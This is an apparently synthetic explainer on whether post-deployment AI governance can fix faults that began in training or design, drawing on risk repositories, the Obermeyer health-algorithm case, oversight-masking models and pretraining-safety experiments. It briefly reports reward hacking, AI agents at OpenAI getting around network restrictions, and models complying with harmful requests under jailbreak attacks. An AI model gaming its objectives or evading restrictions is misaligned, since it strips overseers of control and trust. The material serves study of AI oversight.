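# Can AI governance that acts after people rely on a system reach failures that began earlier?

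## What is the timing problem, and which failures begin before people rely on a system?

AI governance is the set of rules, checks and remedies that governments, companies and courts use to try to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Much of it begins only after a system is on sale and in use, when a reviewer reads the output, a regulator collects incident reports or a family sues. The faults often began earlier, and a developer may have introduced them months before the first customer arrived. The timing problem is whether a safeguard that starts after people depend on a system can still deal with a fault that was there from the beginning.

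Companies usually add safeguards after people have come to rely on a system, as they did with companion chatbots, which are marketed as friends or confidants. Mother Jones (2025) described a wearable device called Friend, whose advertising promised that it would "never bail on our dinner plans". The magazine also reported lawsuits in which families say that at least three American teenagers killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, among them ChatGPT and Character.AI. The companies behind those two products have since announced new safety features, and Character.AI said it intended to block children from open-ended chat. Whether or not the courts find that the chatbots contributed to the deaths, the new features came after the teenagers had come to depend on the products.

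### Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust here means a person's or institution's expectation that a system will perform well, which leads them to check it less. For example, a driver who trusts a navigation app stops reading the road signs. Some legal scholars object to talk of trusting a system at all. Angel (2026) argues in *The Legal Life of Trust* that policy has come to treat trustworthiness as a property of the AI system instead of the corporation behind it, and that this plays down the vulnerability and imbalance of power that mark a relationship of trust. The objection is fair, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot depends on the decisions of a company she has never dealt with.

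Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, without checking each case. *REL-A.I.*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, takes this behavioural view of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from text to produce text. Researchers had mostly compared a model's expressions of confidence with its accuracy; this method also measures whether people rely on what the model tells them. Trust usually makes people more likely to rely on a system. *The Validation Trap*, an essay on chatbots that agree with their users, cites a review by Lee and See that treats trust as a driver of reliance where a system is complex and hard to interpret. But people can also rely on a system they distrust, as when a nurse follows a scheduling tool because the hospital insists. One way reliance goes wrong is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output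 over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

Delegation goes further than reliance because a person or institution hands a system a task or decision along with the authority to carry it out. In *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, Engin (2025) describes decision authority and autonomy as moving along continuous scales until they cross thresholds where a different kind of governance is needed. An institution may therefore be unable to say exactly when it delegated a decision.

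Oversight also needs to be distinguished from control, because regulators and researchers often use the words interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for technical and operational steps that people take before or during deployment to prevent a failure, such as programming hard limits into a fuel-injector pump. Oversight takes place after the fact or at the level of policy and governance. It includes correcting wrong decisions, holding a firm liable, letting people appeal to a human, and collecting reports of accidents and near misses. Oversight can also aim at prevention, but then it needs control to prevent the failure. For example, testers who red-team a system attack it before release to find its weak points, but somebody still has to fix them.

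Both oversight and control can be early or late. An early measure is a rule, test or design choice that someone applies before people rely on the system, and a late measure is a rule, check or remedy that someone applies once they do. Red-teaming before launch is early oversight, while a spending cap that a bank imposes on its trading software after a bad week is late control. The line between a system and its safeguard is also partly a management decision. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. If managers define the system as the machinery alone, a bad part that the inspector rejects is a failure caught afterwards. If they include the inspector, the system has worked as intended.

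### From cause to remedy

A failure of this kind has five stages: cause, release, trust, harm and remedy. It begins when someone makes or neglects a choice in a way that will later hurt people. At release, people outside the team that built the system get access to it. As they use it, they trust it more and check it less. The fault then harms someone, and the remedy is whatever companies, courts or regulators do about it. A failure is early if its cause was in place before people came to rely on the system.

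A remedy can remove the cause of a failure by changing the data, design, training or institution that produces it. It can also stop the harm by blocking the effect while the cause remains, or repair the harm by compensating or restoring people after the failure has hurt them. Character.AI's plan to keep children out of open-ended chat would stop a harm for children without necessarily changing the underlying model. A successful lawsuit would repair a harm as far as money can. Post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence about a product's performance after it is on sale or in use, can show that one of these remedies is needed but does not provide any of them by itself.

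Real cases don't always follow this order. Developers retrain and update their products while people are using them, so a company can introduce a new fault into a service that its customers have already trusted for a year.

Some harms don't depend on anyone trusting the system. In January 2026 the chatbot Grok drew worldwide scrutiny after reports that people could use it to make non-consensual sexual images, including some of minors. Monash Lens' *Responsible AI is now a governance risk, not an ethics debate* describes this as a capability that should have been blocked at the design stage. The problem began early, but the people in the images had not relied on Grok. Whether late safeguards can work is a simpler question for such misuse, because they don't have to get a user who has stopped checking to pay attention again.

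### Where an early failure can start

Training is the most familiar place for such failures to begin. A language model goes through pretraining, the large initial stage in which it learns from data, and then post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour. Language models and other machine-learning systems take on faults from their data. If a program for spotting skin disease is trained on few pictures of dark skin, it will make more mistakes on dark skin from its first day in a clinic. The training objective can also be at fault. In reward hacking, a system learns to score well on the measure its trainers reward without doing what they wanted.

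A model can also do damage by learning exactly what its builders asked for, if they asked for the wrong thing. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an AI agent, a program that works with some independence, to reduce time-to-fill, the number of days a vacancy stays open. The manager sets the goal but leaves the method to the agent. An agent could meet that target by passing over anyone with a long notice period. Nobody would have chosen to reject those applicants, and a later audit that measured the agent against its target would find that it had succeeded.

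Failures can also begin with how a system is presented. Buyers learn from Friend's advertising what sort of thing they are getting before they talk to it. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, classify the risks that arise when people attribute social roles to chatbots. Someone who sees a chatbot as a counsellor will weigh its advice as a counsellor's, however accurate the model is. The chatbot format itself may have a similar effect. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* proposes that a single authoritative answer, opaque reasoning and ease of use create an illusion of authority, which weakens users' own judgement, and that employers and other institutions then spread the habit by requiring people to use the tools.

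An institution that buys a system can introduce a fault that the developer did not. According to *Trust as Infrastructure*, a personal blog post, hospitals often adopted clinical models without requiring developers to show that the models worked on local patients, and the people who knew a model's limits were not necessarily the ones who decided whether to use it. A model that works for patients in one city can be wrong for patients in another. In that case the failure began with the purchase, and inspecting the developer's code would not uncover it.

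People make all of these decisions, which is easy to forget once software acts on its own. An article on AIhub calls it a category mistake to explain a failure by a system's "autonomous nature", because the phrase draws scrutiny away from the people who chose the training runs, permissions and terms of deployment.

### What the risk counts measure

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers compiled from other people's lists and classifications, is the closest thing to a full count of AI risks by timing. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) began with about 770 categories of risk, and the March 2026 version has 1,725, from 74 documents. The researchers had enough information to code 1,480 of the categories by cause. Of those, 62% occur after deployment, 13% occur before it, and 25% either span both periods or have no clear timing.

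The MIT AI Risk Repository's timing variable records the stage at which a source document presents a risk as occurring. Coders follow the source's wording and, according to *Repository Updates* (2024), add no interpretation of their own. They count a product as deployed once end users, and not only developers, are using it. If a source describes a risk by its effects, coders record the stage at which those effects occur, even if the failure began earlier. The coding therefore cannot show that most failures begin after deployment, or that measures taken then are well timed.

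The MIT AI Risk Repository entry *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* attributes unequal performance across groups to design decisions and biased training data, both of which come before release. The unequal outcomes reach people only when somebody uses the system. Authors can therefore place the same fault in the same program before or after deployment, depending on whether they write that its training data left out some patients or that it works badly for those patients.

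A finer breakdown gives a rough idea of how many risks in the post-deployment category could have earlier causes. The largest group, 18% of the coded risks, is harm that people cause deliberately after deployment, mostly through misuse. The next largest, at 14%, is harm that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment. Unintended misbehavior often comes from tendencies a model acquired in training, so a good part of that 14% probably began before release. The exact share is unknown because the coding doesn't separately record when each problem began.

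The figures also reflect what authors chose to write about, not how often things go wrong or how badly. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that too much attention to risks after deployment may lead people to overlook threats from development itself. They add that their categories simplify a process in which companies deploy, monitor and retrain models in cycles.

Reported incidents are concentrated even more heavily after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classes only 2% of them as pre-deployment. Such a low share is almost guaranteed, because an incident generally enters the record once something has happened to somebody. The tracker also attributes 35% of incidents to malicious actors, and in those cases it may not matter whether the victim trusted the software.

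### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of acting at the right time is older than AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, stated it in 1980 in the form people still cite. While a technology is young and still possible to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

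Control becomes difficult largely because of entrenchment, the build-up of habits, investments and interests around a system. A hospital that has retrained its staff and rewritten its procedures around a diagnostic tool will be reluctant to drop it, even with evidence of a fault. *When Time Hardens AI Risk*, a self-published article, makes the related claim that some AI-generated conclusions grow more persuasive and more dangerous to an institution the longer they persist. The article contrasts this with the common expectation that models improve with time and early errors fade. Both could happen at once, since a developer may correct a model while one of its old conclusions remains in a case file.

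Collingridge worded his dilemma more carefully than many who later used it. He called late control costly and slow, but not impossible, and suggested ways to keep technologies easier to change. The dilemma is also a problem for early measures, because a regulator who acts before release may have all the power needed but not know what to look for. It concerns whole technologies, though, and a single product may be easier to assess. A hospital can test a diagnostic model on its own patients before buying it, without foreseeing what AI will do to medicine.

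### Two strengths of the claim

Critics of late governance make a weak claim and a strong one, and often don't distinguish between them. The weak claim is that late measures are less effective than early ones because they catch fewer failures, cost more, or arrive after someone is hurt. Evidence can settle this case by case, and the answer may differ between a chatbot and a benefits system. The strong claim is that late measures cannot work, because the failure lies in how judgement and authority shift from people to systems before anyone has identified a risk. On this view, what a reviewer or court was meant to protect is already gone by the time it acts.

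Gavaza argues in general terms that governance can break down even when nobody can point to a bad output. Language systems help shape how people interpret a question, how confident they feel and what strikes them as relevant. If nobody recognises the system as a cause of those judgements, "risk is displaced rather than detected".

*Social Reliance and Platform-Induced Authority Inversion in Conversational AI* attributes the shift to how companies position their products. By presenting chatbots as something to consult about stress, habits and daily decisions, companies move everyday judgement towards systems that nobody designed to hold such authority. The paper calls this authority inversion and argues that it persists even when the model behaves well.

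Both works are self-published arguments without experiments. The authority inversion paper is based on companies' public communications and observed product behaviour. Another paper from its publisher, *Integrity and Semantic Drift in Large Language Model Systems*, carries a notice that it has not been peer reviewed and that its identifier shows only that the document exists and where it came from. The arguments may still be right, but they offer a hypothesis with very little reason to believe it.

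Niu (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Chancellor Trap*, drawing on the administrative history of imperial China. Niu argues that AI-supported decision-making can make an organisation's failures less visible to the public and harder to contest, while the underlying risk stays as high as before. If that is right, late measures have a second problem besides their timing, because most of them wait for a visible failure.

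*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that auditors and courts could keep up with banks and government agencies, but that no committee can reconstruct thousands of decisions that a system makes in milliseconds. This rules out human review of each decision, but not every form of control. Engineers control a fuel-injector pump, which also runs too fast for anyone to supervise, by setting limits in advance.

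The phrase "before any risk is identified" creates a separate difficulty for the strong claim. People's judgement shifts whenever they consult a doctor or an encyclopaedia, usually for the better, so anyone who calls the shift a failure has to show a loss, such as a reduced ability to notice mistakes or to change one's mind. *Interpretive Authority*, a researcher's post about chatbots and emotion, at least suggests measuring whether repeated conversations narrow the range of interpretations that a user will still consider. The research behind the post so far consists only of simulations, in which added policy constraints cut a score for overriding the user's interpretation from 32.4% to 14.1%. A study with 48 people was planned but had not taken place.

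"Cannot work" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a late measure cannot remove the cause or that it cannot stop the harm, and the first does not imply the second. *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*, an opinion post about fabricated citations at a law firm, conflates the two. It argues that policy is structurally insufficient because the error forms in the model's internal state before any text appears, where no human sees it. But a lawyer who looks up each citation before filing will find the false ones wherever they formed, so the court will not see them even though the model goes on inventing cases. The post also objects that supervision cannot keep pace with the volume of output. This is harder to answer, but it concerns the effort checking takes, so it supports the weak version.

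## When is a late measure unable to reach an early cause?

No late measure can keep an early cause from arising, because nobody can change the past. But this does not establish the strong claim that late measures cannot work. If a medicine bottle reaches a pharmacy with a misprinted label, the pharmacist can still replace the label, refuse to sell the bottle, or pay for the treatment of a customer who took too much.

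The argument is incomplete because a past event usually leaves something behind. A developer that has already chosen its training data can still retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off. To conclude that a measure is too late to help, and not only too late to prevent the cause, a critic has to show that nobody can still remove the cause, stop the harm or repair it. Five conditions would each rule out some of these remedies, but whether any of them holds for a particular system is a question of fact.

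### Five conditions under which a late measure fails

The simplest case is when the harm is complete before the measure acts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control over advanced AI with this in mind. Somebody must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". If nobody can reverse a decision, somebody must be able to prevent or constrain it beforehand. On this account, a regulator with legal powers, good information and real independence still has no control if it can act only afterwards. The paper's example is an incident at OpenAI, where AI agents under test got around network restrictions. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

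Evidence for this condition would come from comparing the time from a faulty output to irreversible harm with the time from the first sign of trouble to an effective response. A false citation may sit in a draft for days before a lawyer files it, which leaves time to check it, but an automated trade leaves almost none. The condition applies to individual cases rather than whole systems, because a recall that comes too late for patients treated in January may still protect those treated in March. This condition supports the strong claim by itself only where the first harm is a disaster.

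A late measure can also fail because the person checking the system is not in a position to see the fault. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how the model performed across a population.

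*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows mathematically that even an audit of the failure rate across the whole population can pass a system that fails a small group badly. If the group makes up 1% of cases and the auditor samples cases in proportion, the full audit must be about 100 times as large as the sample needed from that group to support a guarantee for it.

Sometimes the checker makes the same mistakes as the system. Companies often use one language model to grade another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. A model that served as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers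 as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Buying the checker from another company helps less than one might expect. On that leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only about two percentage points after accounting for accuracy. The more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes, whoever had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. The 60% doesn't prove that the models share a source, because some exam questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. The rate may also differ in other kinds of work.

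To test for an invisible fault, an organisation can give a sample of cases to someone with a separate source of truth, such as a laboratory result or a later diagnosis. If that person finds faults that the usual checker misses even with plenty of time, telling the checker to be more careful will not help, but moving the checker might. The study that exposed the sepsis model's faults was a late measure.

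Reliance can also weaken a checker who could once see the fault. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe failures that "degrade correction" by weakening the people and institutions that would have caught them. They use "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. Routine successes widen the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. The paper is a perspective piece, and its graph of the gap is an illustration that isn't based on measurements.

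However, checking less is sometimes reasonable. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as reduced monitoring in a repeated game between users and developers, where checking takes effort. When that effort is small and the punishment for unsafe behaviour is meaningful, developers in the model tend to provide safe systems and users adopt them widely. A user who checks a seemingly good system less often saves effort, and loses out only if the system gets worse or was never as good as it seemed.

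A manager could test whether reliance has weakened reviewers by planting known errors in the material they check, tracking the share they catch over several months, and comparing them with a group that does not use the system. If the reviewers improve after a warning or a lighter workload, their attention had lapsed. If they don't, they may have lost skill, which takes much longer to rebuild.

A late measure may also fail because withdrawing the system costs too much or there is nothing to go back to. deVadoss gives a rule for when the cost is too high. Suppose the system fails at a rate p₁, the human fallback fails at a lower rate p₂, and using the fallback costs f per task, measured in units of the harm from one failure. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only if f is less than p₁ − p₂. For example, if a program errs in 5% of cases and staff err in 2%, going back to staff is worthwhile only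 if it costs less per case than 3% of the harm from one error. A regulator who counts only failures will favour withdrawal however expensive the fallback is. The rule is elementary algebra, and deVadoss tests it only on synthetic data.

It also assumes that the fallback makes fewer errors than the system, which may stop being true. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing a system does not bring back the skilled staff and working knowledge it displaced. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) describes a hospital whose oversight committee has the authority to suspend a system but no safe way to run the service without it. A contractual right to terminate is weak evidence that the hospital could safely stop using the system. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that firms test their fallbacks by using them, and calls a fallback "fictional" if the manual process behind it has withered away.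 A hospital could find out how well it copes without its system by switching it off for a day and counting the delays and errors.

Finally, a fix may hide the symptom and leave the cause. For example, a company's hiring program might give low scores to people with career breaks, and the company might respond by adding a few of them to every shortlist. The complaints would stop, but the scores would stay low, and the company might later use them to decide whom to train. The patch may be good enough if the scores are used only for the shortlist. It fails if the cause affects other decisions, if the patch stops working, or if managers take the absence of complaints as proof that the program is sound. Testers can look for a remaining cause by switching the patch off and by trying cases that its designers did not have in mind. Experiments are needed to find out whether later training works like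 such a patch on a language model.

Each of these conditions leaves some remedy available. If the harm is complete, the victim may still get compensation. If reviewers have stopped paying attention, the developer can still retrain the model, and a hospital that cannot do without a system may be able to correct it while it runs. The strong claim is most plausible when several conditions apply at once, as when a system that nobody can replace does irreversible harm through a fault that nobody in charge can see. Some systems may fit that description, but a critic has to show this for each one.

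### A worked example

An invented case puts numbers on these conditions. A benefits office uses a program to decide 10,000 applications a month, and 2% of its decisions are wrong in a way that harms the applicant. Staff review the decisions and correct some of the wrong ones. The number of harmful decisions that get through each month is:

harm = cases × fault rate × (1 − share caught)

| Situation | Fault rate | Share caught | Harmful decisions a month |
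|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive review | 2% | 60% | 80 |
| Review after staff come to rely on the program | 2% | 20% | 160 |
| The same weak review, with the fault rate halved | 1% | 20% | 80 |
| No review at all, with the fault rate halved | 1% | 0% | 100 |

Reliance doubles the harm although the program has not changed. The office can bring the harm back to 80 by halving the fault rate or by getting its reviewers to pay attention again, and under the formula both work equally well. But a lower fault rate doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. Even with no review, the better program harms fewer people than the original one does with weak review. Halving the fault rate need not be an early measure, though, because the developer could retrain the program a year after launch.

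Now suppose the office takes six months to notice that its reviewers have become inattentive. By then the program has made 960 harmful decisions, at 160 a month, and withdrawing it undoes none of them. The office can pay the money it owes, but it cannot give a flat back to someone who lost it over unpaid rent. Withdrawal may also prevent fewer future errors than expected. If staff who have not decided an application in years got 1.5% of them wrong, they would make 150 harmful decisions a month, only ten fewer than the program and its inattentive reviewers.

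The formula treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to catch. If a certain kind of error leaves no trace in the case files, reviewers will catch none of those errors, however attentive they are. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, in which case halving the fault rate would help somewhat less than the table suggests.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

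In a case from American health care, researchers could compare human correction with a change to the cause. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra help if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. For scores above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

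The hospital used the score as a measure of need, but the developer had trained the program to predict cost. Black patients generated about $1,801 less in medical costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

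An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The auditor would have missed the fault because the audit, like the program, used spending to measure need. The fault appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' illnesses.

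The doctors' discretion was a check on the score, and it corrected very little of the bias. The researchers compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size that they selected by other rules:

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those chosen | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, with doctors' discretion | 19.2% | 3.3% |
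| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By predicted illness alone | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Compared with random choice, actual enrolment raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing by predicted illness raised it by 8.6 points within the same score bands and by 10.9 points without them. The last column shows that the patients enrolled after the human check were no sicker as a group than a random draw would have been. The doctors were not solely responsible for these results, because enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and on where a patient's doctor practised, and the simulations could use only what was in the records. The hospital also didn't prompt doctors to consider anyone below the 55th percentile, so the score had already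 limited which patients they would consider.

Changing what the program predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This counts against the strong claim, because they found the early cause and showed how to remove it after health systems had relied on the program for years.

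New York regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, the company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or show that there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). More than four years later, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". Developers were still presenting cost predictions as predictions of health needs.

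None of the five conditions fully explains this. The fault was public and a remedy existed, so a late measure could have reached the cause in many places where nobody applied it. Nakagomi (2026), in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, describes a parallel in an ordinary medical device, the pulse oximeter, which clips to a fingertip to measure oxygen. Pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen levels in Black patients, and the bias persisted for well over a decade after researchers documented it. Nakagomi concludes that awareness is not enough unless institutions also measure the disparity routinely and hold someone accountable for it.

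The developer could probably have caught the cost problem before release. When the study came out, Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient". Later work suggests that such an audit can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method for spotting biased prediction targets to the same problem, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the fairest of three targets. But its researchers already knew what was wrong with using cost as a target, and an auditor in the early 2010s might not have known.

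### How correction can hide the fault

Even a successful correction can do damage if it removes the evidence that the system is faulty. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*. If reviewers fix a program's errors before anyone records the results, the records reflect the combined performance of the program and its reviewers. A manager who reads them will think the program is better than it is, and may give it more to do.

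Azevedo's model has an agent that performs tasks and a corrector that catches a fixed share of its errors. Raw competence is the agent's estimated success rate before correction, and corrected quality is the rate afterwards:

corrected quality = raw competence + (1 − raw competence) × share caught

The masking index is corrected quality divided by raw competence. In the paper's main example, raw competence is 0.667 and the corrector catches 70% of errors, so corrected quality is 0.90 and the index is 1.35. The agent therefore looks 35% more competent than it is without correction. In simulations, a policy that relied only on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

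The figure of 35% depends partly on a modelling choice. The agent in the example succeeds 80% of the time, but its estimated competence is lower because the model discounts old evidence and treats an agent without evidence as having no competence. If one starts from the true 80%, the same corrector brings quality to 94% and the index drops to about 1.18. The index is also a poor measure for very accurate systems. Attentive reviewers in the invented benefits office raise accuracy from 98% to 99.2%, which gives an index of only 1.01, even though they keep 60% of the program's errors out of the final decisions.

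Azevedo recommends starting corrections near the beginning of a chain of tasks. In a software company, one program might write code, another review it, three more test different aspects of it, and a last one decide whether to ship it. Better review improves the code that all three tests receive, so one correction protects several later steps. Stages that depend on the same source also tend to fail together. In one simulation, this shared dependence barely changed average quality, but quality at the final stage fell by 29% when the shared source failed, a danger that would be missed by monitoring only the average.

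An upstream measure can still come late. A company can put a better reviewer near the start of a workflow years after its customers began to rely on the product. The argument is for acting close to the cause, whether or not that means acting before release.

In the model, review also cannot raise quality beyond a certain point. Suppose an agent gets 55% of its tasks right and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the work they look at. To deliver 80% quality, they have to review at least 85% of the output. Reviewing everything would raise quality only to about 84%, so an organisation that needs 90% must find a better agent, better reviewers or a different way to divide the work. Its existing review cannot work because of how good the agent and the reviewers are, not because of when the review takes place.

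All of this evidence is simulated. Most of the experiments compare Azevedo's formulas with a simulator built on the same assumptions, so their close agreement shows that the mathematics is consistent but shows little about real organisations. A reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items is somewhat closer to practice, and its analysis also favoured working on the review stage before putting more effort into the final gate. The paper does not compare its method with strong alternatives. It also assumes that correctors always catch the same share of errors, whereas real reviewers may grow careless after a run of good results. Masking could then be more dangerous than the model implies, because managers might cut back on review just as it was getting worse.

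Azevedo's most practical advice is that an organisation should record a system's output both before and after anyone corrects it. This advice hardly depends on the simulations, and an organisation can start following it with a system it has already used for years.

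## Can later training or monitoring correct what a model learned earlier?

Further training can correct much of what a language model learned earlier, but the correction often wears off or fails in situations the developers did not test.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across hundreds of billions of words or more, mostly from the web. This gives it its knowledge of language and the world, along with any bad advice in the text. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples and rewards to teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They do most of their safety work at this stage. They or their customers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower task.

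Developers usually post-train a model before release, but they can do it again once millions of people use it. Experiments on post-training therefore give some idea of how well a repair after release could work.

A repair can remove a learned behaviour or only suppress it. A model with a suppressed behaviour behaves well in ordinary use, but an unusual request or a little unrelated training can bring the behaviour back. If researchers find a case where it returns, they know it was only suppressed. They can't test every situation, so they can't prove that a behaviour is gone.

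### Is the earliest start the best?

Safety training might work best from the beginning if faults that enter early are hard to fix later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), by Sam, Goyal and colleagues, tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the content was dangerous, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help. For some models, they also put a marker into harmful text. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on safe text, and a fourth model did so throughout.

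They tested the models after pretraining, then after ordinary post-training, and then after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Even harmless fine-tuning like this tends to weaken a model's refusals, so the last test shows how durable the safety training is.

The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated text from the model. With the ordinary method, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining and after post-training, and a start at about 20% held up best after the mathematics. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. The other method, SafeBeam, follows several possible continuations at once and drops the ones that the model links most strongly with the harmful-text marker. SafeBeam usually worked best with models trained with the marker from the beginning, but a start at 20% or 60% was better against attacks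 optimised by computer to defeat refusals.

Sam and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that a model may need a grasp of language before it can learn lessons about safety, while longer practice helps it learn the marker. Starting earlier also meant more safety material in total, so the effect of timing is harder to isolate. But more material didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

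The experiment is evidence against the rule that earlier is always better. But the models that started late had been trained only on safe text until then, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer can let a model learn something harmful and fix it afterwards.

### Early and late lessons compared

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, compared the two stages more directly by training models to check their own writing. They inserted a short verdict on whether the passage was safe after about every hundred words of training text, and ended the text after any passage judged unsafe. Their main models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. They included the verdicts only in pretraining for some models, only in post-training for others, and in both stages or neither for the rest.

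All the models that had gone through standard safety training refused almost every harmful request made openly. The researchers therefore used attacks to get around refusals, some by tampering with the start of the answer and others by altering the request. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Stage at which the model saw the verdicts | Attack through the answer | Attack through the request, first test set | Attack through the request, second test set |
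|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

On each of the three tests, post-training alone achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that the two stages achieved together. But the early lesson still made a difference, and on the last test it cut the remaining failures from 7.4% to 1.6%.

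Straight after pretraining, models pretrained with the verdicts completed 2.9% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 9.9% for models pretrained without them. This benefit disappeared after post-training on examples that contained no verdicts. Later training can evidently remove good behavior as well as bad, so a developer that gets pretraining right still has to protect the result.

The early lesson also helped models recognise harm. Models that had seen the verdicts in both stages identified 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models that had seen them only in post-training, though they also raised slightly more false alarms. They were also harder to attack at every size that Li and colleagues tried, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, models with only the late lesson quickly got better at recognising harm as their size increased. The early lesson may therefore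 matter less for commercial models, which are far larger, but the experiment did not test models of that size.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples soon erased self-checking from models that had learned it only in post-training. Models that had learned it both before and during post-training kept it longer, with the help of two protections. The researchers assumed that a company controlled the model, so it could mix about 30 of its own training examples into a customer's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a check. Removing both protections raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Much of the apparent durability of the early training therefore came from safeguards that the company has to keep applying. A company that lets people download a model can't apply them to those copies.

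Another early measure is to remove harmful material from the training data, but models can sometimes infer what the developer removed. Li and colleagues showed this with small models trained on invented drugs and their effects. They deleted every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a given injury, but kept the statements about side effects. Under attack, the model still gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, because it could infer that answer by reversing the side-effect statements it had learned. Deleting those statements too brought the figure close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary medical questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

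### What models read about AI

Models also learn from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects a model's alignment, meaning how far it acts as its developers intend. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic writing, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

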